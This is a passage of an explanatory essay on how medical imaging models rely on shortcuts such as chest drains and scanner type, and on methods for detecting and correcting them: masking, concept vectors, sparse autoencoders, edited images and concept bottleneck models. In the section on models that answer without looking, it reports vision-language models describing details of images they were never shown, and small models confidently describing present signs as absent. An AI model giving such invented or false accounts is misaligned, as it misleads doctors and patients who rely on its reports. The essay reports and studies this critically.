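Newer models, which learn from X-rays and the radiologists' written reports, may still have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them. Five were better at detecting a collapsed lung when the image showed a drain, and the sixth performed close to chance on most conditions. All six were also poorly calibrated. Three gave almost every patient a probability near 50%, so a patient could not have applied a personal threshold to those numbers, even though two of the three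 models ranked patients reasonably well.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of one of the six, MedCLIP. Its AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This small gap does not by itself rule out a shortcut. Each group contained both sick and healthy patients, so a model that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both and show no gap. More encouragingly, both scores are above 0.8, which suggests that the model can tell sick from healthy patients when the drain is no help. This is still uncertain, because another model had supplied the drain labels for the healthy patients, and three of the five images that the researchers checked by eye had the wrong label.

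### Hiding the part that matters

The drain studies depended on researchers already suspecting drains. Researchers can also look for shortcuts they have not thought of, by hiding the part of the image a doctor would examine and testing whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They trained separate networks on complete images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images with everything except the lungs blacked out. They made each kind of mask in two versions, one following the outline of the lungs and the other using a rectangle around them.

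A network could still detect pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74 when a rectangle covered the lungs in the X-rays. A simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60, so the network must have used other information too. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of images without the lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible.

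Networks trained on complete images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs showing. Some of this difference may reflect real signs of disease, because some of the five conditions studied can appear outside the lungs. An enlarged heart lies between them, and fluid collects around them. When the researchers showed the whole rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline, the results improved considerably. Part of the difference may also come from the masking itself, since the networks had seen no blacked-out X-rays in training.

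The same study included photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for signs of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the cup, the hollow in its centre. On these photographs, the masking test seemed to show that the network was working properly, since it scored 0.78 when shown only the disc and 0.58 when the disc was hidden.

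Sourget and colleagues then changed the size of the mask for only one group, either the patients with glaucoma or the healthy ones. A small change was enough for the network to separate the two groups perfectly, which suggests it was judging the size of the disc. A larger opening also shows a little more of the surrounding tissue, so size may not be the full explanation. Size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, though doctors are also sometimes misled by large or small discs. A heat map of this network could highlight exactly the right place and give a doctor false confidence. Because disc size varies between populations, a model that relied on it could be less accurate for some of them.

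*SHORTKIT-ML* instead examines the numbers that a network computes from each image before giving its answer. The software tests whether those numbers reveal a patient's sex, age or race beyond what the diagnosis would explain. On one chest X-ray dataset, 6 to 8 of its 13 methods detected sex in each of seven networks. However, three of the 13 always reported a shortcut on artificial data that contained none. Of the other 10 methods, 3 to 5 detected sex on the first dataset and only 2 or 3 did so on a second. Even a correct detection shows only that the information is available to the model, a limitation that Hill and colleagues also noted for the knee.

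### Models that answer without looking

Some current models accept both an image and a written question, and reply in sentences. This allows a new kind of shortcut, in which the model answers from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six standard tests without the images. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They often described details of images they had not been given.

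The percentage includes lucky guesses. A model that answers 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly with images would keep 77% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them. Answering correctly without an image does not prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

For their most persuasive result, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it scored higher than every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. High scores on such a test are therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

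Choosing better questions only partly helps. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without the images, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer, as a careful doctor would have.

A model can also discuss a finding fluently in clinicians' terms while failing to detect it. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five small open models on 6,048 chest X-rays, of which 432 showed a collapsed lung. Two of the models missed all 432. Their explanations mentioned the right signs but described them as absent, without expressing any doubt. Both models failed again on a second dataset in which radiologists had outlined every collapsed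 lung. A version of one model with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of the original 432.

Those two models answered only 52% and 53% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%, so their overall accuracy was enough reason to reject them. MedGemma is a better example of how an average can hide a weakness. It was the most accurate of the five, at 70%, but it missed 62% of the collapsed lungs. These were small models, so we can infer little from the results about the best systems available today. But the results do show that a doctor cannot treat a fluent explanation as proof that the model has detected the signs it names.

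### How a shortcut changes a patient's decision

An invented example shows how a shortcut could affect treatment. Suppose 10% of the patients who get a chest X-ray at a hospital have pneumonia. Staff use a portable scanner for 60% of the patients with pneumonia, many of whom cannot walk to the radiology department, and for 20% of the others. The numbers for 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner | Total |
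| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Share with pneumonia | 25% | about 5% | 10% |

A model that recognised only the type of scanner would give a probability of 25% for every portable image and about 5% for every other image. At this hospital, both probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. The model would have an AUROC of 0.70 without using any information about the lungs.

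Now suppose a second hospital buys the model. Pneumonia is just as common there, but staff use portable scanners for everyone. The model gives every patient a probability of 25%, when the true risk is 10%. One patient has told her doctor that she would want treatment only if her risk was at least 20%. Because the model puts it at 25%, the doctor starts a treatment that she would have declined if she had known the true figure. The doctor asked about her values and applied them correctly, but relied on a wrong probability.

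Conversely, at a hospital with no portable scanners, every patient gets a probability of about 5%, so someone who would want treatment at 8% can go without it.

At the first hospital, the 25% figure is correct for patients scanned with the portable scanner as a group. But a doctor who already knows that a patient was too weak to walk may count that fact twice, as with the family history and the breast cancer score.

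### Whether testing can catch shortcuts

Someone who thinks a well-tested prediction is enough can reasonably reply that the second hospital could test the model on its own patients before using it, correct the probabilities and keep monitoring the results. None of this requires the model to share a doctor's concepts.

The reply works in the scanner example. If the 25% were right, about 25 of the first 100 patients would have pneumonia. The hospital would find about 10, a difference too large to be explained by chance. It could correct the probability to 10% without learning that the scanner was responsible. This would prevent the harm, but every patient would then get the same 10%, which the hospital could have told them without the model.

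Real models often detect some signs of disease as well as shortcuts, so correcting for the shortcuts can preserve something useful. Kina and Petersen (*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, 2026) trained a network on X-rays where 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. Its AUROC was 0.995 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and none of the others did. When only the patients without a collapsed lung had drains, it was 0.23, which means the network usually scored a patient without a collapsed lung higher than a patient with one.

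They then recalibrated the probabilities separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. If *r* is the model's probability, *g* is the rate of disease in the patient's group and *q* is the common rate, the formula for such an adjustment is

corrected probability = (*q*/*g*) × *r* / [(*q*/*g*) × *r* + ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *g*)) × (1 − *r*)]

In the scanner example, *g* is 25% for portable images and *q* is 10%, so a probability of 25% for a portable image is corrected to 10%. If the model also detected signs in the lungs and gave 50%, the corrected probability would be 25%, and a patient with a threshold of 20% would still choose treatment.

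In Kina and Petersen's experiment, recalibration brought the AUROC to 0.73 on both kinds of test images. The network had therefore learned real signs of a collapsed lung, but the drain's influence had hidden them. The method works only if someone has identified the shortcut and can tell whether it is present for each new patient. The knee study suggests there may be many other shortcuts to identify.

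Local testing is least helpful for catching shortcuts that work everywhere. If a model detects collapsed lungs by looking for drains, it will do well on a hospital's own archive when most patients there with a collapsed lung have drains. Routine monitoring may then keep showing good results while the model misses untreated patients. Zech and colleagues similarly warned that a pneumonia model that relies on signs of a portable scanner may perform well at one hospital after another and still be of little use to doctors.

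To catch this failure, testers have to check the model's results separately for patients without drains, or use only images from before treatment. Both approaches require them to know that treatment changes the image. Software can help them find such differences. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically sorted the images of collapsed lungs into clusters according to the model's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster where the model made many errors, compared with 84% in a cluster where it made few. A person still had to recognise the difference. The same method did not separate bone X-rays with metal implants from those without, although the model performed differently on the two groups.

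Monitoring also has practical limits. The hospital has to find out who really had the disease, which can take years for a cancer risk score. If the disease is rare, even a large test leaves much uncertainty. Testing the pneumonia model on 3,807 images from Indiana only narrowed its AUROC to between 0.745 and 0.885. None of these studies followed a diagnostic model in everyday use, so they do not show how quickly monitoring would detect a shortcut or how many patients would receive wrong probabilities in the meantime.

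The evidence therefore supports only part of the case for agreeing on concepts first. The concepts testers need here, such as "drain", "portable scanner" and "already treated", are not signs of disease, so a model could match doctors on every sign of pneumonia and still rely on the type of scanner used.

For an individual patient, though, a doctor who learned that a high probability came mostly from the scanner could discount it before the hospital had collected any results of its own.

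## Can clinical concepts be found in a model that is already trained?

Doctors need to know when a probability reflects the scanner used rather than the patient's condition, so that they can discount it. This can't be seen directly in a trained model. Each layer of a neural network turns the image into a long list of numbers, called activations, which aren't labelled as responses to bone spurs or to the scanner. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to match activations to concepts clinicians could name. If these methods were reliable, developers could train a model on diagnoses alone and then check whether it used the findings clinicians use.

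### Testing a concept that someone has chosen

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, a direction in a model's activations that separates images with a concept from images without it. Developers could use this vector to test whether bone spurs influence a knee model's score for grade 3.

1. They collect X-rays that show spurs, and random X-rays for comparison. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
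2. They run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. They fit a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* has length 1 and points straight across this boundary, towards the images with spurs.
4. For each X-ray that readers graded 3, they calculate how the model's score for grade 3 would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of *v*.
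5. They count the share of these X-rays for which the score would rise.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for image *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for grade 3. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score rises as each activation increases. The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of *v* and adds the results.

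Suppose the layer has only two activations and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). Four knees might give these results.

| Knee | Gradient | Calculation | Derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 | 1.4 |
| C | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 | −0.2 |
| D | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 | 0.8 |

The derivative is positive for three of the four knees, so the share is 0.75.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new comparison images, and use a t-test to check whether the average share differs from 0.5. A concept that passes has a consistent influence, though perhaps a tiny one. If the shares from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would pass easily. The share also doesn't depend on the size of each derivative, so a knee whose score would barely rise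 counts as much as one whose score would rise sharply.

The share of knees with positive derivatives also doesn't explain the result for an individual patient. A knee without spurs can have a large positive derivative, because the derivative describes what would happen if the activations shifted towards "spurs". A surgeon who learned that 90% of grade 3 knees had positive derivatives would know something useful about the model, but not why it had graded a particular knee 3.

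To test the method, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture. The word always named the object in some training sets but was often wrong in others. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without words to see whether they had relied on them. The concept scores closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at heat maps of the same networks, they correctly identified whether the object or the word mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. They were roughly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

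The medical test in the same paper is now old, but it shows what the method can offer a doctor. It used a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with severe disease had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. But for grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a high score, which fits the network's frequent grading of mild cases as 2. The doctor whom the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight. She could make this specific criticism only because the test used her concepts.

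Agreement with doctors was not always reassuring, though. Doctors grade retinopathy partly by looking for scars from laser treatment. A network that relied on these scars would match the doctors' reasoning, but like a model that detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain, it would be no help to untreated patients.

### Searching for features that nobody has chosen

Concept activation vectors can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round, by splitting a model's activations into many candidate features that people then try to name. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations *x* as a sum:

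*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of one feature in this input, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation while allowing only a few strengths to be above zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then respond to one recognisable thing, such as fluid around the lungs, whereas a single activation may respond to several.

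Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied this method to MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They split 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 256 were active at a time. There were too many features to examine by hand, so they used a language model, GPT-4o, to describe a feature from text associated with inputs that did and did not activate it. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to predict which new inputs would activate the feature.

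Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Some of the best descriptions were of real findings, such as a winding or calcified aorta, but one of the clearest features responded to the word "however" in a report. GPT-4o was not given the X-rays, so some features may have a visual meaning that it could not recognise.

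*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for two image models tested on CT and MRI scans. A separate AI model picked the correct description of a feature from five candidates for 83 of 100 features in one image model and 70 of 100 in the other. Guessing would get about 20 right. But these were the 100 most coherent features out of as many as 8,192, whereas Bouzid and colleagues counted all of theirs. The study also excluded diseased patients, so the descriptions covered things like anatomy and scan type, and the results provide no evidence about signs of disease.

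None of these percentages comes from clinicians. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) kept about 5,000 of 1.5 million candidate patterns from a chest X-ray classifier, but the radiologists' assessment of the explanations was still only planned. About 900 of the 5,000 patterns concerned medical devices or flaws in the image. The method also combined each X-ray with the text of its report, so a pattern may come partly from what the radiologist wrote. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) compared a model's features with clinical findings more directly. The features most active for breast masses and suspicious calcifications often lined up with the areas marked as abnormal in the data, but the analysis also found confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions.

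A feature without a description may still matter to patients. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, extracted features from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests, and tested whether they predicted 141 diagnoses one to four years later. Nearly half of the image features that predicted disease did not appear consistently in radiologists' reports. People who looked at the scans could recognise one of these features as severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. It predicted later infections, including sepsis.

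Another feature, somewhere around the liver and gallbladder, had no clear description. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 73 of these associations also appeared at a hospital in another state. The feature was more common in patients whose gallbladder had been removed, but that did not explain the associations. Of the 96 associations, 52 remained after Holland and colleagues adjusted for related features and for characteristics such as age and smoking. They suggest the model may have learned a sign of disease that clinicians have not yet recognised.

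If so, a rule limiting models to named findings would discard useful information about a patient's risk. But the feature might also be a mixture of several findings, or reflect the circumstances in which people get abdominal scans. A doctor could tell a patient how often people with this feature became ill, but could not yet say what the feature was or whether treating it would help.

### Present but not necessarily used

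A successful match shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses this information for its diagnosis. A network that has learned about bones in general may compute the size of every bone spur and still base its grade on bone texture.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. Its developer, Harrison.ai, looked for directions in the model's activations that separated images with a finding from images without it. On new images, the direction for joint space narrowing had an AUROC of 0.914, and the one for osteoarthritis 0.842. On chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.965 for a breathing tube and 0.956 for a pacemaker, but only 0.797 for a collapsed lung. The devices were easier to detect from the activations than the collapsed lung, which is one reason a model might come to rely on devices as shortcuts.

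The directional derivative goes further than such a match because it measures whether the diagnosis score responds to the concept. Researchers can also change the activations directly. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a test that adds a finding's direction to the activations for images without that finding. If adding the direction makes the model more likely to write the finding's name, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to, the direction influences what the model writes. But a model could write "joint space narrowing" more often without using narrowing to assess the severity of the disease.

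Bouzid and colleagues tried a similar intervention, known as steering, on MAIRA-2. It sometimes changed only the intended part of a report, but at other times it changed unrelated parts or had no visible effect. Success varied by feature, even though the researchers had chosen features with clear descriptions.

Another approach is to remove the information. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) ranks activations by how well they detect a finding, then sets the best ones to zero to test whether the model relies on them. *Mammo-FM* (2025) instead ranks sparse features by their Shapley values, which estimate each feature's average contribution to the predicted risk of breast cancer across different combinations of the other features. This ranking measures the features' effect on the model's prediction, so a shortcut could rank first, although the paper describes the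 top features as those most causally linked to cancer risk.

All these tests are harder to interpret when concepts overlap. In the Harrison.ai model, the directions for osteoarthritis and joint space narrowing had a similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Moving one step along the narrowing direction therefore also moves 0.82 of a step along the osteoarthritis direction. If the output changes, the cause could be the narrowing or something else that usually comes with osteoarthritis, such as spurs. Similarly, *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* found that heart abnormalities and calcification in the lower chest shared some activations, so switching off one finding may impair the detection of another.

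*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* interprets overlaps between the model's directions for different findings as a sign that the model groups findings as a radiologist would. The overlaps may also arise because certain findings occur in the same patients. For example, the directions for a breathing tube and a central venous catheter had a similarity of 0.75, and very ill people often need both.

### When the example images contain the shortcut

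The images that define a concept can be misleading. Suppose all the X-rays with bone spurs come from one clinic and all those without come from another. A classifier may then separate them partly by the marker that identifies the clinic, and the vector labelled "bone spurs" will point partly towards that marker.

In a simple example, one activation measures spurs and the other measures the marker. If both sets of images include the marker equally often, the vector is (1, 0). If the marker and spurs always occur together and separate the images equally well, the vector is about (0.71, 0.71). The table gives the directional derivatives for two models.

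| What the model uses | Gradient | Derivative with balanced examples | Derivative with unbalanced examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only spurs | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.4 |
| Only the clinic's marker | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.4 |

When the examples are unbalanced, both models appear to use bone spurs, and the derivative is positive for every knee. Repeating the test with new comparison images would not reveal the mistake if those images also came from the other clinic. Developers can balance the examples only for differences they know about.

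Chest drains create the same difficulty. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a classifier whose training data showed a drain in every patient with a collapsed lung, so examples from that data cannot be used to tell the disease from its treatment. The study therefore marks the part of each X-ray where a feature is most active and asks an AI model whether the marked structure is evidence of a collapsed lung or merely tends to accompany it, as a tube or wire might.

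A concept found in a trained model can be familiar to doctors and still be of little use to them. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the most important concepts in its answers was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Any doctor would understand this concept and could point to the wires, but they are a sign that somebody already suspected the patient was ill, so a model that relies on them adds little to what the doctor knows.

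### Editing one finding at a time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the image instead of the activations. The masking experiments hid whole regions of an X-ray, which also removed everything else in them. A more precise test would compare two images that differ in a single finding. Such pairs hardly ever occur naturally, but an image generator can create them by producing a counterfactual image, which shows how the same patient's X-ray might have looked with the finding added or removed.

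In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a short written instruction. Two radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six findings, including pneumonia and a lung mass, the requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of cases. The tool was less successful with emphysema and small lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both from later tests.

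They then gave four existing diagnostic models X-rays with no reported findings, each paired with a version that had one finding added. In all four models, adding one finding also changed the predictions for others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for a hernia. Ark+, a large model trained on many chest X-rays, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another, perhaps because sick patients often have several.

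This kind of shortcut is a problem for the idea that shared concepts are enough, because a model also has to draw the same inferences from a finding as clinicians do. A lung mass is a genuine clinical finding, and a model might identify every mass that radiologists do but wrongly treat it as evidence of a hernia.

However, the edits sometimes changed more than intended. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images in which the tool had added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those with each of the other findings, so a model that predicted an enlarged heart for those images was often right. Unrelated findings rarely appeared, so these visible side effects do not explain the changed predictions for hernias. But Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also leave traces too subtle for people to see, and a model could respond to those. The tool also needs an instruction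 in words, so it cannot be used to test a feature that nobody has named.

Edited images can also help to correct a model. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on real NIH X-rays and edited versions of them, and compared it with an existing public model trained only on real NIH images. The table gives each model's AUROC on NIH images held back from the new model's training and on images from a Spanish hospital that neither model had seen. The existing model may have been trained on some of the held-back NIH images, so its NIH figures are probably too high.

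| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | Spain, real images only | Spain, with edited images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
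| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Most of the gains were much smaller in Spain, where only hernia detection improved greatly and mass detection became slightly worse. Because the comparison model already existed, other differences in training may account for part of the improvement. For some findings, more real data helped more than editing did. Ark+ reached 0.877 for pneumonia on the Spanish images.

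When Cooke and colleagues repeated the editing test on the new model, most of the shortcuts had gone, but a smaller one had appeared in the opposite direction. Every edited training image had exactly one finding added, so the model had learned that the presence of one disease made others less likely. If a patient had both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, the model might therefore underestimate the probability of one of them. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to some of the training images, or recalibrating the model's probabilities.

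## Can a model be made to decide through clinical concepts?

Cooke and colleagues changed the images that a model learned from but left its design alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a design that puts the findings on the path to the diagnosis. The first part of the model, *g*, takes an X-ray *x* and predicts a fixed list of findings *ĉ*, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part, *f*, receives only those predictions and calculates the grade *ŷ*:

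*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The list is a bottleneck because information about the image has to pass through it to reach the second part.

A surgeon can read the predicted findings next to the grade and change one of them. If the model predicts a spur that is really a flaw in the image, the surgeon sets that value to zero and the second part of the model recalculates the grade. A model that predicts findings and grade side by side doesn't allow this, because its grade doesn't depend on the findings. Concept activation vectors make such a correction less precise, since moving the activations towards one finding often moves them towards others.

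### The knee experiment

Developers need training images with labels for both the findings and the diagnosis. They can then train the two parts in different ways:

- **Independent:** the first part learns to predict the findings, and the second learns to predict the grade from the findings that human readers recorded.
- **Sequential:** the first part learns in the same way, but the second learns from the first part's predictions, so it can adjust to their errors.
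- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising (error in the grade) + *λ* × (error in the findings). The developer chooses *λ*, and a small value puts little weight on getting the findings right.

Koh and colleagues compared these methods on 36,369 knee images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They used ten findings: spurs and sclerosis at four places around the joint, and narrowing on its inner and outer sides. They left out eight others, such as cysts, mostly because those findings were too rare to learn. They merged grades 0 and 1, leaving four grades. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in grades.

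| Model | Error in the grade |
| --- | --- |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 |

Making the model base its decision on the findings did not reduce its accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The bottleneck models also identified the findings more reliably than searching a trained network for them. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the readers' findings, compared with 0.72 for the best linear classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained on the ordinary network's activations.

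The accuracy result is less surprising given that readers assign the Kellgren–Lawrence grade from these same findings. The findings nearly define the grade, so they should be enough to predict it. Predicting a patient's pain or her recovery after surgery would be a harder test, since X-ray findings are a much weaker guide to either.

The design also gave some protection against shortcuts. In a separate experiment, the researchers pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against the same kind of background during training. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a feature such as a black wing, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training and the model couldn't easily use the background to predict them.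 The design would not help if the shortcut accompanied the finding itself, as when all the X-rays with spurs come from one clinic.

### How much corrections help

To measure how much corrections help, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's predicted findings with the readers' findings, starting with those that had helped most on a separate set of images. Replacing two of the ten reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were replaced, because its second part had learned from the readers' findings. But a joint model with a very small *λ* became slightly worse when it received the correct findings.

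The gain is probably larger than a surgeon would achieve. The readers recorded spurs and sclerosis only for participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. A recorded spur therefore also shows that one of the patient's knees had a grade of at least 2 at some visit, which a surgeon looking at a single X-ray wouldn't know.

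Real experts also make mistakes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) studied corrections using pictures of invented robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they are. The researchers wrote the rule, so they knew every correct answer. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table gives the accuracy of a standard bottleneck model that used the right list of body parts.

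| Source of the corrections | None | Up to 1 per robot | Up to 3 | All uncertain parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it corrected only the one body part most likely to change the answer. Further corrections introduced new errors and removed more than half of the gain. The language model was about as accurate as the expert overall, but made most of its errors on whether the robot had knees, which the bottleneck model could not detect either. If surgeons and models both struggle with slight narrowing of the joint space, a surgeon's corrections may help less than you would expect from the surgeon's general accuracy.

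### From disease to finding

A bottleneck model can still draw poor inferences from the findings. The models that Cooke and colleagues tested raised their prediction of a hernia when a lung mass appeared, and the second part of a bottleneck model could learn the same false connection. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tried to prevent this with a system called XpertCausal. They used 40,083 chest X-rays with their reports, 11 findings and 6 labels (five diseases and "no relevant finding"). A radiologist specified which findings each disease can cause, and how strongly.

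| Label | Strong link | Weak link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected cancer | Mass, nodules, irregular centre of the chest | Opacities, pleural disease |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, consolidation, infection | Nodules, opacities, pleural disease |
| Fluid around the lungs | Pleural disease | Mass, absent lung markings |
| Heart failure | Enlarged heart | Irregular centre of the chest, opacities, pleural disease |
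| Collapsed lung | Absent lung markings | Pleural disease |
| No relevant finding | Unremarkable | None |

Pleural disease here means an abnormality of the lining around the lungs. Consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material.

Most bottleneck models calculate directly from findings to diagnosis. XpertCausal starts with the diseases and calculates how likely each finding would be, using a formula called noisy-OR:

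P(finding | diseases present) = 1 − (1 − *b*) × ∏ (1 − *w*ⱼ)

Each disease *j* that is present has its own chance *w*ⱼ of producing the finding, and *b* is the chance that something else produces it. The finding is absent only if none of these causes produces it, so the formula multiplies the chances that each cause fails to produce it and subtracts the result from 1. Training adjusts the weights *w*ⱼ, but a weight stays at zero wherever the radiologist saw no link. After training, the weights averaged 0.727 for strong links and 0.095 for weak ones.

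Suppose that only two diseases are possible, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia, and that the X-ray shows pleural disease. Let *b* be 0.05, and let 10% of patients have fluid and 20% pneumonia, independently of each other. For a patient with both, the chance of the finding is

1 − (0.95 × 0.273 × 0.905) = 0.77

Bayes' rule then works back from the finding to the diseases.

| Diseases present | Probability before the X-ray | Chance of the finding | Probability after the finding |
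| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 72% | 5% | 27% |
| Pneumonia only | 18% | 14% | 19% |
| Fluid only | 8% | 74% | 44% |
| Both | 2% | 77% | 11% |

The probability of fluid has risen from 10% to 55%, and that of pneumonia from 20% to 30%. If a doctor looks at the image and corrects the finding to "absent", the probability of fluid falls to 3%. The real system makes this calculation for all 11 findings and every combination of labels, using the predicted probability of each finding rather than a yes or no.

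Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with a version that learned the links from data without the radiologist's table, an earlier bottleneck model that used a decision tree, and a plain network. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Same formula, links learned from data | 0.763 | 0.010 |
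| Decision tree on the findings | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Plain network, image to diagnosis | 0.683 | 0.038 |

The 0.11 difference in AUROC is not a reliable measure of what clinical concepts add, because the plain network is a weak baseline. In the same study, a network of the same type predicted the findings with an average AUROC of 0.801, including 0.907 for "unremarkable" and 0.842 for pleural disease. These two findings nearly match the labels "no relevant finding" and "fluid around the lungs", so a well-trained plain network should have scored much higher than 0.683. The decision tree is also a weak baseline, since a single tree can give only a limited number of different probabilities. The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, which differ only in the radiologist's table and show a gain of 0.034.

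The labels are another reason for doubt, because a program extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same radiologists' reports by searching for listed phrases. A radiologist who has concluded that a patient has pneumonia will tend to mention the signs that support it, so findings and diagnoses may agree more closely in the reports than in the patients. One of the 11 findings, "infection", is almost a diagnosis. The researchers also measured the low calibration error on an artificial mix of patients, because they had removed many of the normal X-rays before dividing the data into training and test sets. An advantage of this design is that a hospital could put its own disease rates into Bayes' rule, but it would have to check the resulting probabilities.

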